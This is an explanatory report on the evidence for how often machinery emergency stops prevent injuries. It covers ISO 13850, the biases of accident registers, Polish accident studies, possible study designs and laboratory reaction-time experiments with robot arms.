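# How often emergency stops prevent machinery injuries: the evidence

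## What is an emergency stop, and what must happen for it to prevent an injury?

An emergency stop is a control that a person operates on purpose to halt a machine when danger has arisen or is about to. The most familiar type is a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background, but it can also be a cord along a conveyor, a bar across the front of a mill or a pedal on the floor. European law requires manufacturers to fit at least one to most machines.

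Moving machine parts catch, crush, cut and strike people, and the injuries are often severe. Old US statistics in the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, suggest that such accidents cause about 18,000 amputations and more than 800 deaths a year. An emergency stop can prevent some of these injuries, but only if someone operates it in time, so its value depends on how quickly people act, how quickly the machine stops and how quickly the injury happens.

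### Forms of the emergency stop

The main international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action and meant to avert hazards as they arise or reduce existing ones. The hazards may be to people, the machine or the work in progress. Many presses of the button therefore have nothing to do with injury. For example, an operator who presses it to save a jammed gearbox is using it as ISO intends.

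The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), listed the controls a designer could choose from: mushroom-headed buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and, for some applications, foot pedals without a protective cover. According to the European Commission's guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, the button is the usual choice. If a machine might catch both of the operator's hands, a pedal or a bar that another part of the body can push may be better. Where the danger zone is long, as on a conveyor, a rope lets a person stop the machine from any point along it.

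A person has to pull an emergency-stop rope some distance, with some force, before the machine receives the command, and in 1996 ISO told designers to take both into account. ISO also required, with rare exceptions, that the machine stop automatically if the rope breaks. John Etherton, then at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, described another weakness in a 1987 handbook chapter, *The Use of Safety Devices and Safety Controls*. He drew a trip wire with a switch at each end and warned that someone might pull it in a way that one of the switches would not detect.

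Trip bars are a borderline case. A trip bar is a bar or cable that stops a machine when a person being drawn into it pushes or pulls the bar. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes one on a rubber mill, a machine with heavy rollers. If a worker trips, loses balance or is drawn toward the mill, the worker's body presses the bar and the rollers stop. The bar must be positioned so that the machine stops before any part of the worker reaches the danger area. OSHA also describes a triprod, a bar that hangs above the same sort of mill and works only if the operator pushes it by hand.

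OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* groups both kinds with photoelectric sensors as "safety devices", whereas ISO's 1996 list includes bars among the emergency stops. The difference matters because a worker who stumbles against a bar doesn't have to notice the danger or decide to stop the machine. Buttons require both, so good results from such bars would not show that buttons work as well.

### How it differs from other safeguards

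Five other safety measures often appear on the same machine or in the same set of work rules. A guard is a physical barrier that keeps people away from moving parts. An interlock stops the machine, or keeps it from starting, while a guard is open. A presence-sensing device, such as a light curtain, stops the machine when it detects a person, without that person having to decide to stop it. An enabling device is a hand-held switch that lets a machine move only while somebody holds it in its middle position. Lockout means disconnecting a machine from its energy sources and locking them off before anyone works on it.

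An emergency stop requires a worker to act at the moment of danger, whereas guards, interlocks and presence-sensing devices provide what the ILO Encyclopaedia calls "passive" safety, which requires no such action. In the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), the Commission's Machinery Working Group refused to count pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners as emergency stops, and expected manufacturers to provide a separate stop as well. An emergency stop also cannot replace lockout. ISO notes that it does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, one of the dangers that lockout addresses.

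### What ISO 13850 requires

The emergency stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it must override the machine's other functions without disabling other protection, such as a means of releasing trapped people. Once someone presses it, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets the control. The reset must not restart the machine; restarting must take a separate command. Each emergency stop must normally act on the whole machine. Designers may divide a large installation into sections, for instance where stopping every linked machine would create new dangers, but they must then make clear at each control which section it stops.

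An emergency stop must be available whenever someone needs it. Some small machines, such as bench drills, have a "flap stop", a hinged yellow flap with a red button on it that covers the ordinary start and stop buttons. Pressing the red button pushes the flap against the stop button underneath. The European Commission's working group rejected the design because the flap can stay open, and pressing the red button then doesn't stop the machine.

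ISO also ranks the emergency stop below other protection. It is a "complementary protective measure", and designers may not use it as a substitute for safeguards. The European Commission gives the reason: "The emergency stop does not itself provide protection." It is meant for dangerous situations that arise despite the guards and sensors. Etherton likewise saw it as a way to cut power when the measures that keep people and moving parts apart have failed. He worried that using the stop might lead people to remove safeguards afterwards, so he wanted a restart procedure that made sure the safeguards were back in place. Because the emergency stop is a backup, the number of injuries it could prevent depends heavily on the rest of the machine, and is small when the guarding is good.

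The standard exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. EU law has a narrower test than this second exemption, which could be read to cover any machine that injures people faster than they can react. Under the Machinery Regulation, the successor to the Directive, a machine is exempt if an emergency stop would not shorten the stopping time, or would not make possible the special measures that the risk calls for. The Commission's example is a machine that cannot stop much faster than it does with its normal stop control without becoming unstable or breaking up.

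That test compares one stop control with another and does not include human reaction time. The law may therefore require an emergency stop on a machine whose tool closes in a fraction of a second, even though nobody could press the button in time to save a finger already under the tool. The button may still help in a slower emergency. But the presence of an emergency stop is no evidence that pressing it would prevent the injuries the machine typically causes.

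### Stop categories 0 and 1

An emergency stop halts a machine in one of two ways. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts the power to the machine's actuators (the motors, cylinders and other mechanisms that move it). In a category 1 stop, the control system uses that power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, and cuts it only once the machine has stopped. Besides switching off electricity, the 1996 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard mentions disengaging a clutch and blocking the fluid supply to a ram as ways to cut the power. The designer chooses the category based on a risk assessment.

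Category 0 is often not the faster of the two. A heavy spinning drum, for example, coasts after its power is cut. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), a trade magazine's guide, recommends electrical or mechanical braking for loads with high inertia because a brake stops them sooner than cutting the power does. The guide also describes an unstable load on a high-friction machine, which might topple if the machine halted abruptly. In that case, a category 1 stop deliberately takes longer and ramps the speed down. The European Commission points out that the power to certain parts sometimes has to stay on even after standstill, because a raised part would otherwise fall.

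Control Design reports that most emergency stops are category 1 but gives no count. The category matters less for preventing injuries than how long the machine takes to stop, which also depends on its mass, speed, friction and brakes.

### From the dangerous event to standstill

For purposes of prevention, the ILO Encyclopaedia recommends looking at an accident as a sequence of events. A successful emergency stop is a sequence too:

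1. The dangerous event starts. A turning shaft catches a worker's sleeve, say.
2. Someone notices, either the worker or a colleague nearby.
3. That person decides to stop the machine.
4. That person reaches the control and presses it.
5. The machine runs down to a standstill.

Several of ISO's rules shorten these steps. Designers must arrange the stop so that a person can decide to use it without weighing the consequences, which shortens step 3. The rules that the control must be red and yellow, be present at every operator station and work with a single action all shorten step 4. For step 5, EU law requires the machine to stop as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

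Step 2 is harder to design for. When designers decide which parts of an installation each control should stop, ISO tells them to consider whether people can recognise a hazard by sight, noise or smell. But the first labelled moment on the 1996 edition's timeline is when a person becomes aware that an emergency stop is necessary. By then, a worker with a caught sleeve may already have lost much of the time available.

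Four durations describe the sequence. The response time runs from the start of the dangerous event to the pressing of the stop, and so includes noticing, deciding and moving the hand. The reach time is its last part, in which the hand travels to the control and presses it. The run-down time runs from the press to the machine's standstill. The time to injury runs from the start of the dangerous event to the first serious harm, supposing that nobody stops the machine. The stop prevents the injury if

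**response time + run-down time < time to injury.**

In an example with invented numbers, a slow roller catches a worker's sleeve and would draw the hand into the rollers after 4 seconds. The worker takes half a second to notice, half a second to decide and 1 second to reach and press the button, a response time of 2 seconds. The roller takes another second to run down, so it stops after 3 seconds and the worker is unhurt. If the button were out of the worker's reach and a colleague needed 4 seconds to get to it, the roller would stop too late. If nobody noticed, nobody would press the button, and even a very good brake would not help.

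The condition is slightly too strict for machines that slow down steadily. A roller that loses speed evenly over 1 second turns only as far as it would in half a second at full speed. In the example, then, the sleeve has travelled by standstill only as far as it normally would in 2.5 seconds. If the harm comes after a fixed distance, the worker would escape even with a time to injury of 2.7 seconds, although standstill comes only after 3 seconds. The correction matters more the longer a machine takes to run down, but it doesn't make up for a slow response.

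### Three results of a press

Pressing an emergency stop during a dangerous event can have three results. The first is that it prevents an injury that would otherwise have happened, as with the worker in the example, who had 4 seconds before the hand reached the rollers.

The second is a lesser injury. Suppose the same roller would reach the hand after 2.2 seconds, and someone presses the stop at 2 seconds. The roller is still turning when it catches the fingers, but it stops before drawing in the arm. A stop can also limit harm that has already begun, if the machine would have gone on doing damage. Stopping the machine does not necessarily free the person. Rollers that halt with a hand between them may keep squeezing it, so the European Commission requires that, where necessary, the emergency stop also open the trapping point or allow people to open it.

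The third result is that the press makes no difference. If a blade cuts off a fingertip half a second after the dangerous event starts, a press at 2 seconds does not change the injury. A press also makes no difference if the worker would have pulled free anyway or if the danger was not real. An unneeded press looks like a successful one, because in both cases somebody hit the button and nobody was hurt. To tell them apart, someone has to judge what the machine would have done next, and a bare record of the press does not include that judgement.

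The Commission credits the emergency stop with keeping dangerous situations from becoming accidents and with reducing the severity of the accidents that do happen. Only the first is prevention, because a worker who loses a finger instead of an arm thanks to the stop has still been injured.

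## Is there a figure for how many injuries emergency stops prevent?

There appears to be no published figure for the share of injuries that emergency stops prevent. This answer is tentative because national accident databases may hold relevant data. The Dutch data, which sort accidents by the safety barriers that failed, would be a good place to look next.

General claims are easier to find. Gonet (2018), in *Praktyczne aspekty stosowania urządzeń do zatrzymywania awaryjnego maszyn*, a Polish article on using emergency stops in practice, says they play a basic role in preventing or limiting the effects of emergencies that threaten workers. *ISO 13850*, a blog post by the American National Standards Institute, connects emergency stops with "many" of 312 deaths in US manufacturing in 2013. Even an exact count of those deaths would not measure prevented injuries, because it would include only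 cases in which a stop failed, went unused or was missing.

There are also plenty of figures for the harm that machines do. *Machine Safety in the Workplace*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), classes 738 deaths at work in 2022 as likely related to machinery, though its category, "contact with objects and equipment", is broader than machines. *Nowe maszyny nowe problemy* (Gonet, 2019) reports that about 28.7% of work accidents in Poland involve the use of machines and technical devices. These figures cover harm that happened despite the safeguards in place. A prevention rate also requires the number of people who would have been hurt if nobody had pressed the stop, which official statistics do not count.

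### Why accident registers miss the successes

After a work accident in Poland, a team inspects the machine and its protective devices, and the employer enters the accident in a register (Kania, Cesarz and Andraczke, 2023). The team could note whether an emergency stop was within reach and whether anyone pressed it. But it inspects only after an accident, and under Polish law an accident must result in trauma or death. *Work-Related Accidents and Sharp Injuries in Paramedics*, a hospital study that sets out the legal definition, adds that an event must meet all of the law's requirements to qualify. So if a worker presses the button in time and is unhurt, the event is not legally an accident. At most there will be a near-miss report, if the company collects them and the worker writes one.

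Many statistics also leave out milder injuries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, registers accidents that cause more than three days' absence, according to Bury (2009), in *Metodyka prowadzenia dochodzenia powypadkowego w zakładzie pracy*. In Slovakia, employers must file a detailed report once an employee has lost three days of work, according to *Occupational accidents in Slovak Military Forests and Estates*. Hamajima, Umezaki and Itagaki (2012), who studied mixing and crushing machines in Japan, used data on about 10 fatal accidents a year and about 250 that caused at least four days off work. If an emergency stop means that a hand is bruised instead of crushed, the injury may not appear in any of these statistics.

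In an invented example, somebody presses the stop in 1,000 emergencies that would each have caused an injury without it. The stop prevents the injury in 400 of them, makes it less severe in 200, and comes too late to change anything in the other 400. It therefore helps in 60% of the emergencies. The register, however, includes only the 600 cases in which somebody got hurt, so it leaves out all 400 prevented injuries. The stop helped in 200 of those 600 cases, so anyone working from the register would conclude that it helps in 33% of emergencies.

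The reporting threshold makes the distortion worse. If half of the 200 lessened injuries heal within three days and never reach the register, it will hold 500 cases. The stop helped in 100 of them, so the apparent success rate falls to 20%.

An improvement to the stop can even make the register look worse. Suppose engineers fit a stronger brake, and 150 of the injuries that the old stop merely lessened no longer happen:

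| | Old brake | Stronger brake |
|---|---|---|
| Injury averted | 400 | 550 |
| Injury lessened | 200 | 50 |
| No difference | 400 | 400 |
| Cases in the register | 600 | 450 |
| True share of injuries averted | 40% | 55% |
| Share of registered cases in which the stop helped | 33% | 11% |

Total registered injuries fall from 600 to 450, a sign that something has improved. But a safety officer who looked only at what the stop achieved in each recorded accident would think the new brake was a mistake.

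More records of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they omit injuries that the stop averted entirely. A register with 200 lessened injuries and 400 failures is equally consistent with the stop having helped in 33% of emergencies, if it never averted an injury, and in 93%, if it averted 5,400. The register can therefore only set a lower limit on the true share, and even that limit depends on investigators judging correctly how much worse each injury would have been.

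### What the Polish accident studies found

Some of the most relevant accident data come from Polish research on the technical causes of machine accidents. Marek Dźwiarek's *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems* (2004) uses data on about 700 accidents of all kinds from 1996 to 2002. Dźwiarek sent a questionnaire of about 100 questions to a random sample of factories drawn by Poland's Central Statistical Office. About 20% answered, and the study covered 837 factories. Most of the replies came from large and medium-sized factories, while the National Labour Inspectorate supplied information mainly about small ones. Experts then checked how the factories had classified their accidents.

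Operating a machine had caused 144 of the accidents. In 54 of these, the machine's control system had not worked properly, for example by starting the machine unexpectedly or not stopping it when it should have. That is 37.5%, though the paper gives 36% in its text and 38% in a chart. Dźwiarek attributed the other 90 to errors in the machine's design. He classed normally reversible injuries, such as bruises and simple cuts, as slight, and amputations and deaths as serious.

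| Cause of the accident | Slight | Serious | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 32 | 22 | 41% |
| Other machine design | 83 | 7 | 8% |

(The paper's text gives 7% for the second group, but 7 out of 90 is closer to 8%.) Accidents involving the control system were thus about five times as likely to be serious, and they accounted for 22 of the 29 serious accidents. Part of the gap may arise because investigators probably look harder for a control fault after an amputation than after a bruise, and because machines that can sever a hand may also have more complicated controls. Still, the difference is large for a sample of this size.

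In about 31 of the 54 control-system accidents (58%), the machine lacked a safety function that might have prevented the accident. Most often it lacked an interlock to monitor the position of a guard or a device to detect a person in the danger zone, both of which work automatically. In another 26%, a safety-related component failed because the designers had chosen too low a level of resistance to faults or had not achieved the level they chose. The remaining cases involved software errors (6%), sensitivity to outside influences such as disturbances in the power supply (6%) and safety functions that did not cover every event they should have (4%).

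Dźwiarek doesn't mention emergency stops, so we can't tell how many of the 54 machines had one, whether anybody pressed it, or whether it worked. The 58% is evidence that automatic protection was often missing where people got hurt, but it doesn't compare automatic protection with emergency stops.

Dźwiarek also lists an inadequate response to a sudden event among the main operator mistakes that led to accidents. This finding bears more directly on emergency stops, which depend on someone responding well, usually someone who was busy with something else a moment earlier. He concludes that designers should treat workers' mistakes as normal and build control systems that can cope with them, which is a reasonable argument for interlocks and presence-sensing devices. But his data, like any accident register, leave out workers who responded well and stopped the machine in time, so they can't show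 how often people respond badly, only that they sometimes do.

In a later and much larger study, *Analysis of occupational accidents*, Dźwiarek and Latała (2016) examined 1,035 serious and 341 minor accidents that the Labour Inspectorate recorded between 2005 and 2011. They wanted to find out how the factories using the machines could have prevented these accidents with additional technical measures. For each accident, they looked at the worker's task, the event that caused the injury and the technical safety measures. Tasks and injuries were closely connected. When workers fed material in or took it out by hand, the injuries usually came from rotating tools or from parts closing on the worker. Many other accidents happened while workers were cleaning or correcting the position of material.

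A factory can use these results to choose a safeguard for a particular task, but they depend heavily on how the cases were collected. Three quarters of the accidents in the 2016 study were serious, compared with a fifth of the machine accidents in the 2004 study. The two studies may define "serious" differently, but most of the gap probably reflects which accidents come to an inspectorate's attention. Such records probably include few minor injuries, including any that stayed minor because someone pressed the emergency stop quickly.

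Research of this type can estimate what share of accidents a missing measure would have prevented. Kania and colleagues cite another study's estimate that better equipment design could have avoided 6.9% of serious and fatal accidents in construction. It would be useful to have a similar estimate for emergency stops, such as the share of entanglements in which a button within reach would have saved the worker. But this would measure the benefit of adding stops where they are missing, not how many injuries existing stops already prevent. If factories have already put stops wherever they do the most good, adding more may prevent few injuries even though the existing ones prevent many.

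*Skala i przyczyny obchodzenia urządzeń ochronnych i osłon w Polsce* (Latała, 2012) covers the same years but a different problem, the bypassing of guards and protective devices in manufacturing. Latała found that bypassing caused 22% of machine accidents in that sector, and found no link between bypassing and how badly the worker was hurt. On a machine with a bypassed guard, the emergency stop may be the only protection left, so a working button would matter a great deal in these accidents.

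But 22% is hard to interpret without knowing how common bypassing is on machines that have not injured anyone. Finding a bypassed device in 22% of accidents would be a strong sign of extra danger if only 5% of all machines had one, but no sign of it if 22% did. According to *Defeating protective devices and guards in machinery* (2014), an article on research by Dźwiarek's institute, workers or employers had defeated protective devices in practically every factory studied.

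Studies done elsewhere and since then have mostly started from accidents too. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* covers accidents in which machinery seriously injured or killed someone. In 2026, *Determining the direction of pro-safety activities using selected methods of statistical analysis* correlated workers' seniority with the causes of their accidents and with what they were doing at the time, to choose preventive measures for each seniority group. Such work can improve training and guarding, but better statistical methods can't recover emergencies that ended without injury if they were never in the data.

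### Studies that could measure prevention

Researchers could estimate a rate in at least three ways: by recording every press and what followed, by comparing injuries before and after factories fit stops, or by comparing injured workers with uninjured ones. None of these seems to have produced a published prevention rate for emergency stops. The closest attempt is probably a programme that put emergency stops on fishing winches.

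**Recording presses.** The most direct method would be for the machine's controller to store the time of every press, and for an investigator to find out why somebody pressed the button, what the machine was doing and whether anyone was hurt. Simply counting the presses that ended without injury would overstate how many injuries the stop prevented, because people also press it when nobody is in danger. Suppose the workers in the example above also press the stop 4,000 times because of jams, false alarms and other harmless events. Nobody was injured in 4,400 of the 5,000 presses, or 88%. A manufacturer could accurately advertise that figure, even though the stop prevented an injury in only 400 presses, which is 8% of the total and 40% of those made in real emergencies.

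Video would help the investigator judge what would have happened if no one had pressed the emergency stop, as would data on the machine's speed and the distance between the worker's hand and the danger point. Having two people judge each case independently would also help, since a worker who has just had a fright may overestimate the danger and a manager may play it down. Some cases will remain uncertain, and the study could report a range for them.

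The log also leaves out emergencies in which nobody presses the button. The injury register includes those that ended in injury, so a study would need to combine the two sources. Otherwise a button that is hard to reach would seem very effective, because the few people who pressed it would mostly be those who had plenty of time.

One method is to count injuries per hour of machine use before and after an emergency stop is installed, and to do the same for similar machines that don't get one. Researchers don't have to judge whether each press of the button prevented an injury, because prevented injuries lower the injury rate. The rate also reflects any harmful side effects, such as workers taking more risks because they trust the button.

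Safety researchers already use this design for other measures. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, includes an evaluation of injury prevention programmes in the Spanish region of Valencia. The evaluation compared 556 companies that had adopted a programme with 633 that had not, and followed them for more than three years, but the reviewers rated its quality as low. Even a large comparison can mislead, because companies that adopt a safety programme may differ from the others in ways that also affect their injuries.

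Comparing injuries before and after a factory installs an emergency stop can also mislead, because the factory may have installed it right after a bad accident or an unusually bad year. Injuries would probably fall the next year even if the stop did nothing, since the bad year was partly bad luck. A fair comparison needs machines with a similar accident history that didn't get a new stop.

Injuries on any one type of machine are also rare, which makes real effects hard to detect. *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries Involving Fishing Vessel Winches* describes 35 winch injuries in the southern US shrimp fleet from 2000 to 2011, or about three a year. If every boat had fitted a stop that halved this number, the expected number of injuries over the next three years would have fallen from about nine to four or five. But if winch injuries occur independently of one another, chance alone would produce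 four or fewer in about 6% of three-year periods, even if the stops did nothing. A trial on a few dozen boats would almost certainly record too few injuries to measure the effect.

Machines without an emergency stop are also hard to find for comparison. As Gonet notes, most machines already have one, and a factory cannot lawfully remove a required one for an experiment. But it could add a second button or a longer pull rope to a randomly chosen half of its machines. That would measure the benefit of having a stop closer to hand, which is probably more useful for a factory to know than the benefit of having one at all.

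A case-control study looks like the most practical way to measure the effect of emergency stops. Researchers would compare injured workers with uninjured ones who did similar work on similar machines, and check whether each person had a working stop within reach. If stops prevent injuries, a smaller share of the injured workers should have had one.

Suppose 40 of 100 injured workers had a working stop within reach, compared with 120 of 200 uninjured workers. The odds of having had one are 40 to 60 among the injured and 120 to 80 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio:

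**(40/60) ÷ (120/80) = 0.44.**

If injuries are rare and the groups are otherwise alike, this means that a stop within reach cuts the injury rate by about 56%. The researchers would not need to observe any successful presses to estimate this. They would learn from the uninjured group how common reachable stops are in ordinary work, then infer the prevented injuries from how much rarer such stops are among the injured. Latała's 22% is not based on a comparison with an uninjured group.

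The method works only if emergency stops differ from one machine to another. They probably differ enough, since Gonet reports that inspections sometimes find stops that do not meet the requirements, and even sound ones can be out of a worker's reach. A bigger problem is that a factory that keeps its stops working and within reach probably also maintains its guards and interlocks, so the method would attribute to the stops injuries that the guards prevented. Comparing workers within the same factory would remove much of this bias, and recording the state of the guards on each machine would remove more, but researchers would need data on several hundred injuries on similar machines to make both adjustments.

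## How quickly can a person notice danger, reach the stop and press it?

Accident registers leave out the people who stopped a machine in time, but researchers can measure in a laboratory how long people take to press the stop. Many of the experiments date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when robots were spreading through factories and engineers had to decide how fast a robot arm could safely move near a person. Volunteers who expected trouble usually took between about a quarter of a second and one second to press the stop. Workers who are busy with something else probably take longer, and some may not notice the danger at all.

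### Perceiving, deciding and moving

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, split the response time T for a runaway robot arm into the times needed to perceive the danger (Tp), decide whether to press the stop (Td) and move a hand to it (Tm):

**T = Tp + Td + Tm**

If the arm starts at distance d from the person and approaches at speed v, the time available is d/v. An arm that starts 50 cm away and moves at 25 cm/s therefore arrives in 2 seconds. The paper gives this time as v/d, which must be a mistake, because people would then have more time the faster the robot moved. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a longer report on the same model, also gives v/d at first but later gives d/v.

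In this model, a person can get hurt by responding too late, or by wrongly deciding that the movement is harmless and not pressing the button at all. The total risk is the sum of the two probabilities. The model is therefore more useful than a comparison of average response times, since someone with quick reactions can still misjudge what the robot is doing.

The model leaves out the run-down time. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) includes it by adding the time the robot's controller and brakes take.

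Perceiving typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds (ms), according to Helander and colleagues, and longer if the movement is hard to see. They proposed a single score, λ, for how easy a movement is to perceive. It would depend on the arm's speed, size and visual contrast, among other things, and on what else the person is doing. Below a threshold δ, nobody could be expected to perceive the movement, for instance because the operator's back is turned. Above it,

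**Tp = Ip + Kp · e^−(λ − δ)**

Ip is the shortest possible perception time and Ip + Kp is the longest. If these are 50 and 300 ms, the authors' illustrative values, a movement at the threshold takes 300 ms to perceive, one that scores one unit above the threshold takes 142 ms, and one that scores three units above it takes 62 ms.

So the formula implies that anyone who can perceive the movement does so within 0.3 seconds. That is implausible for a welder who looks up only every few seconds. Helander and colleagues expected the effect of the person's main task to be the hardest part of the model to fit, and they were probably right.

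### Reaching for the button

Moving the hand is easier to predict. Helander and colleagues used Fitts' law, a formula from psychology for how long a hand takes to reach a target:

**Tm = Im · log2(D/S + 0.5)**

The time to move the hand to the button is Im × log2(D/S + 0.5), where D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and Im is a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. If a 4 cm button is 20 cm from the hand, D/S is 5, the logarithm is 2.46, and the movement takes between 172 and 295 ms. At 60 cm, the logarithm is 3.95 and the movement takes between 277 and 474 ms. Tripling the distance adds only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, if the person can reach the button without taking a step.

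Collins (1989) measured reach time directly in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*. A teach pendant is a hand-held control that a worker uses to program a robot while standing near it. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched a robot repeat a task while holding down a touch pad with three fingers. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the emergency stop on a mock pendant. Collins tested ten button positions and two diameters, half an inch and one inch (1.3 and 2.5 cm). Each man made 20 practice stops and then 60 that counted.

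Average reach times ranged from 0.110 seconds, for a large button on the front of the pendant, to 0.169 seconds, for a small one on its left side. Buttons on the front were quickest to reach. Collins thought this was because the hand could move straight to them but had to change direction to press a button on the top or sides. The larger button was faster to reach in all ten positions, but only by about 0.01 seconds on average.

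These figures are much shorter than a full response time because Collins's timer started when the volunteer's fingers left the pad. By then, the volunteer had already noticed the erratic movement and decided to act.

Fitts' law, as Helander and colleagues use it, would predict that doubling the button's diameter from half an inch to an inch should save at least 0.05 seconds on any hand movement of more than an inch. That is about five times the saving Collins found. The measured saving may be smaller because people hit an emergency stop with several fingers or the whole palm, which makes a small button easier to hit than its diameter suggests.

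Even the best and worst combinations in Collins's experiment differed by only 0.06 seconds. A robot arm moving at 25 cm/s covers 1.5 cm in that time. Designers may as well choose the faster position, since doing so has little downside, but the difference will rarely affect whether someone gets hurt.

The button's design probably matters more for preventing failed presses than for making successful ones faster. Some buttons have a shield around them to prevent accidental presses, but people take longer to press these and fail more often. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches (7.6 cm) across works better than an unshielded button of 7/8 inch (2.2 cm), and changing the surface of the mushroom head can reduce failed presses in adverse conditions. After a failed press, the person has to notice and try again, which takes far longer than the hundredth of a second that Collins's larger button saved.

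Hiroyasu Ikeda, Tsuyoshi Saito and Toshinori Suzuki studied buttons fixed beside a machine. Their paper appears in the proceedings of the *8th International Conference Safety of Industrial Automated Systems* (2015), published by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Five men pressed an emergency stop when a lamp lit up 1.5 metres in front of them, while cameras tracked the hand and elbow. In one example, with the button at shoulder height, a man took 0.71 seconds to notice the lamp and press the button when he had to stretch his arm fully, and 0.44 seconds when he stood half a metre closer.

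Tilting the button at 45° gave the shortest time in more than 80% of trials in which height, distance and arm position stayed the same. When those also varied, the advantage was no longer clear, and the researchers declined to name a best angle. Their caution seems justified because the study had only five volunteers.

Ikeda and his co-authors also point out that a person in a hurry may miss the button or fail to push it all the way in. They planned their camera system to detect both errors, but concentrated on speed in this first experiment. Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2016) looked for the best balance between pressing the button quickly and pressing it properly in a follow-up, *Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device*.

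Few standards say exactly where the button should go. Ikeda and his co-authors cite one that requires it to be at least 0.6 metres above the floor, and a semiconductor equipment industry guideline that requires it to be within 3 metres of the working position. Someone 3 metres away, walking at a brisk 1.5 metres per second, would take about 1.5 seconds to get within arm's reach, which is longer than the whole response took on average in any of these experiments.

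Even a nearby worker may be unable to reach the stop. Helander and Karwan describe a factory where two operators looked after welding robots and cleaned a robot's welding tip about 30 times a day. According to their task analysis, an operator doing this job could not reach the emergency stop.

### Stopping a robot that moves unexpectedly

In Japan in 1984, Sugimoto and colleagues tested eleven people in an experiment: seven male students, three women and one person whom Helander and Karwan describe only as "aged". Each pressed a button on a teach pendant to make a robot arm rise, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average, they reacted 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move.

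The two accounts of the experiment differ on how the volunteers stopped the machine. Helander and colleagues write in the conference paper that the volunteers pushed a stop button, but Helander and Karwan write in the longer report that they let go of a button they were already holding. If the longer report is correct, the 0.53 seconds don't include any time to reach for a button, and pressing a separate emergency stop would have taken longer.

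A Japanese safety association used the experiment to support a recommended speed limit of 14 cm/s for robots during programming. At that speed, the arm would travel 19.8 cm in 1.42 seconds, which is the average response time plus two standard deviations. A programmer's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot, so Helander and Karwan concluded that the limit could protect almost anyone who tried to stop the robot.

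That conclusion is too optimistic. At 20 cm, the margin is 2 mm, which leaves almost nothing for the robot's run-down. The figures also imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. If response times followed a bell curve, about 12% of the volunteers' responses would have come before the arm moved. The distribution must have had a long tail of slow responses, so the usual rule that only about 2% of responses lie more than two standard deviations above the average doesn't apply. The share could in principle be as high as 20%, depending on the shape of the tail.

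At 25 cm/s, the limit in the American standard of the time, the arm would travel 35.5 cm in 1.42 seconds and hit the programmer. Helander and colleagues called that limit "clearly arbitrary". In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) also assumed that people would stay 20 to 30 cm away. He recommended a maximum of 17 cm/s for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the person lets go.

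Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. A robot arm moved back and forth between a starting point and a target 20 to 30 times per trial. On three of those movements, chosen at random, the arm went past the target, and the volunteer had to hit a large palm button.

| Arm speed | Average overrun | Approximate response time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 6 cm | 0.40 s |
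| 25 cm/s | about 7.5 cm | 0.31 s |
| 45 cm/s | 10.9 cm | 0.25 s |

The men responded sooner when the arm moved faster, presumably because they could see the overrun sooner, but a faster arm still travelled farther before it stopped. The overrun was roughly 3.6 cm plus the distance the arm covers in 0.16 seconds. The men may have let the arm go a few centimetres past the target before they judged the movement to be an error, and then reacted very quickly. They must have been ready to press, and they had practised on two overruns before each set of trials.

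In the Korean experiment described in *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work* (1993), the arm's speed also significantly affected how quickly people reacted to simulated emergencies, as did the type of failure and which of the robot's axes moved.

The robot's speed made no clear difference to reaction time when people could feel it move. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, had volunteers rest a hand on a small robot and press a key when it started moving. They took about 0.4 seconds whether it moved at 16, 86 or 163 mm/s.

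Fukaya, a researcher at Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety, also compared touch with sight and hearing. At a distance of 50 cm, volunteers took 0.49 seconds to react if they were touching the robot, 0.61 seconds if they were watching it and 0.89 seconds if they could only hear it. The figure for hearing would be worse if it included the 30% of starts that the volunteers missed. At 150 cm, they missed half of the starts by sound alone. The room was about as noisy as an office, and Fukaya doubted that anyone could rely on hearing in a factory, which would be louder.

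He argued that touch works well because a moving robot pushes or pulls the hand, which interrupts whatever the person is doing. A worker has to look at the robot to see it move, but will feel it move even while concentrating on something else. The disadvantage is that the worker has to stay within arm's reach of the danger.

Fukaya's main experiment compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. He replaced the small robot, which had seemed harmless to the volunteers, with an industrial robot that could injure someone. Only each person's outstretched hand was within the robot's range. They held the stop button in the other hand, so they had almost no distance to reach. In some trials they also read numbers aloud from a screen, or added one to each digit before saying it.

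| Task while waiting for the robot to move | Aged 64–75 | Aged 22–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot, nothing else to do | 0.26 s | 0.24 s |
| Watching the robot and reading numbers | 0.38 s | 0.31 s |
| Touching the robot and reading numbers | 0.30 s | 0.23 s |
| Touching the robot and adding to digits | 0.44 s | 0.29 s |

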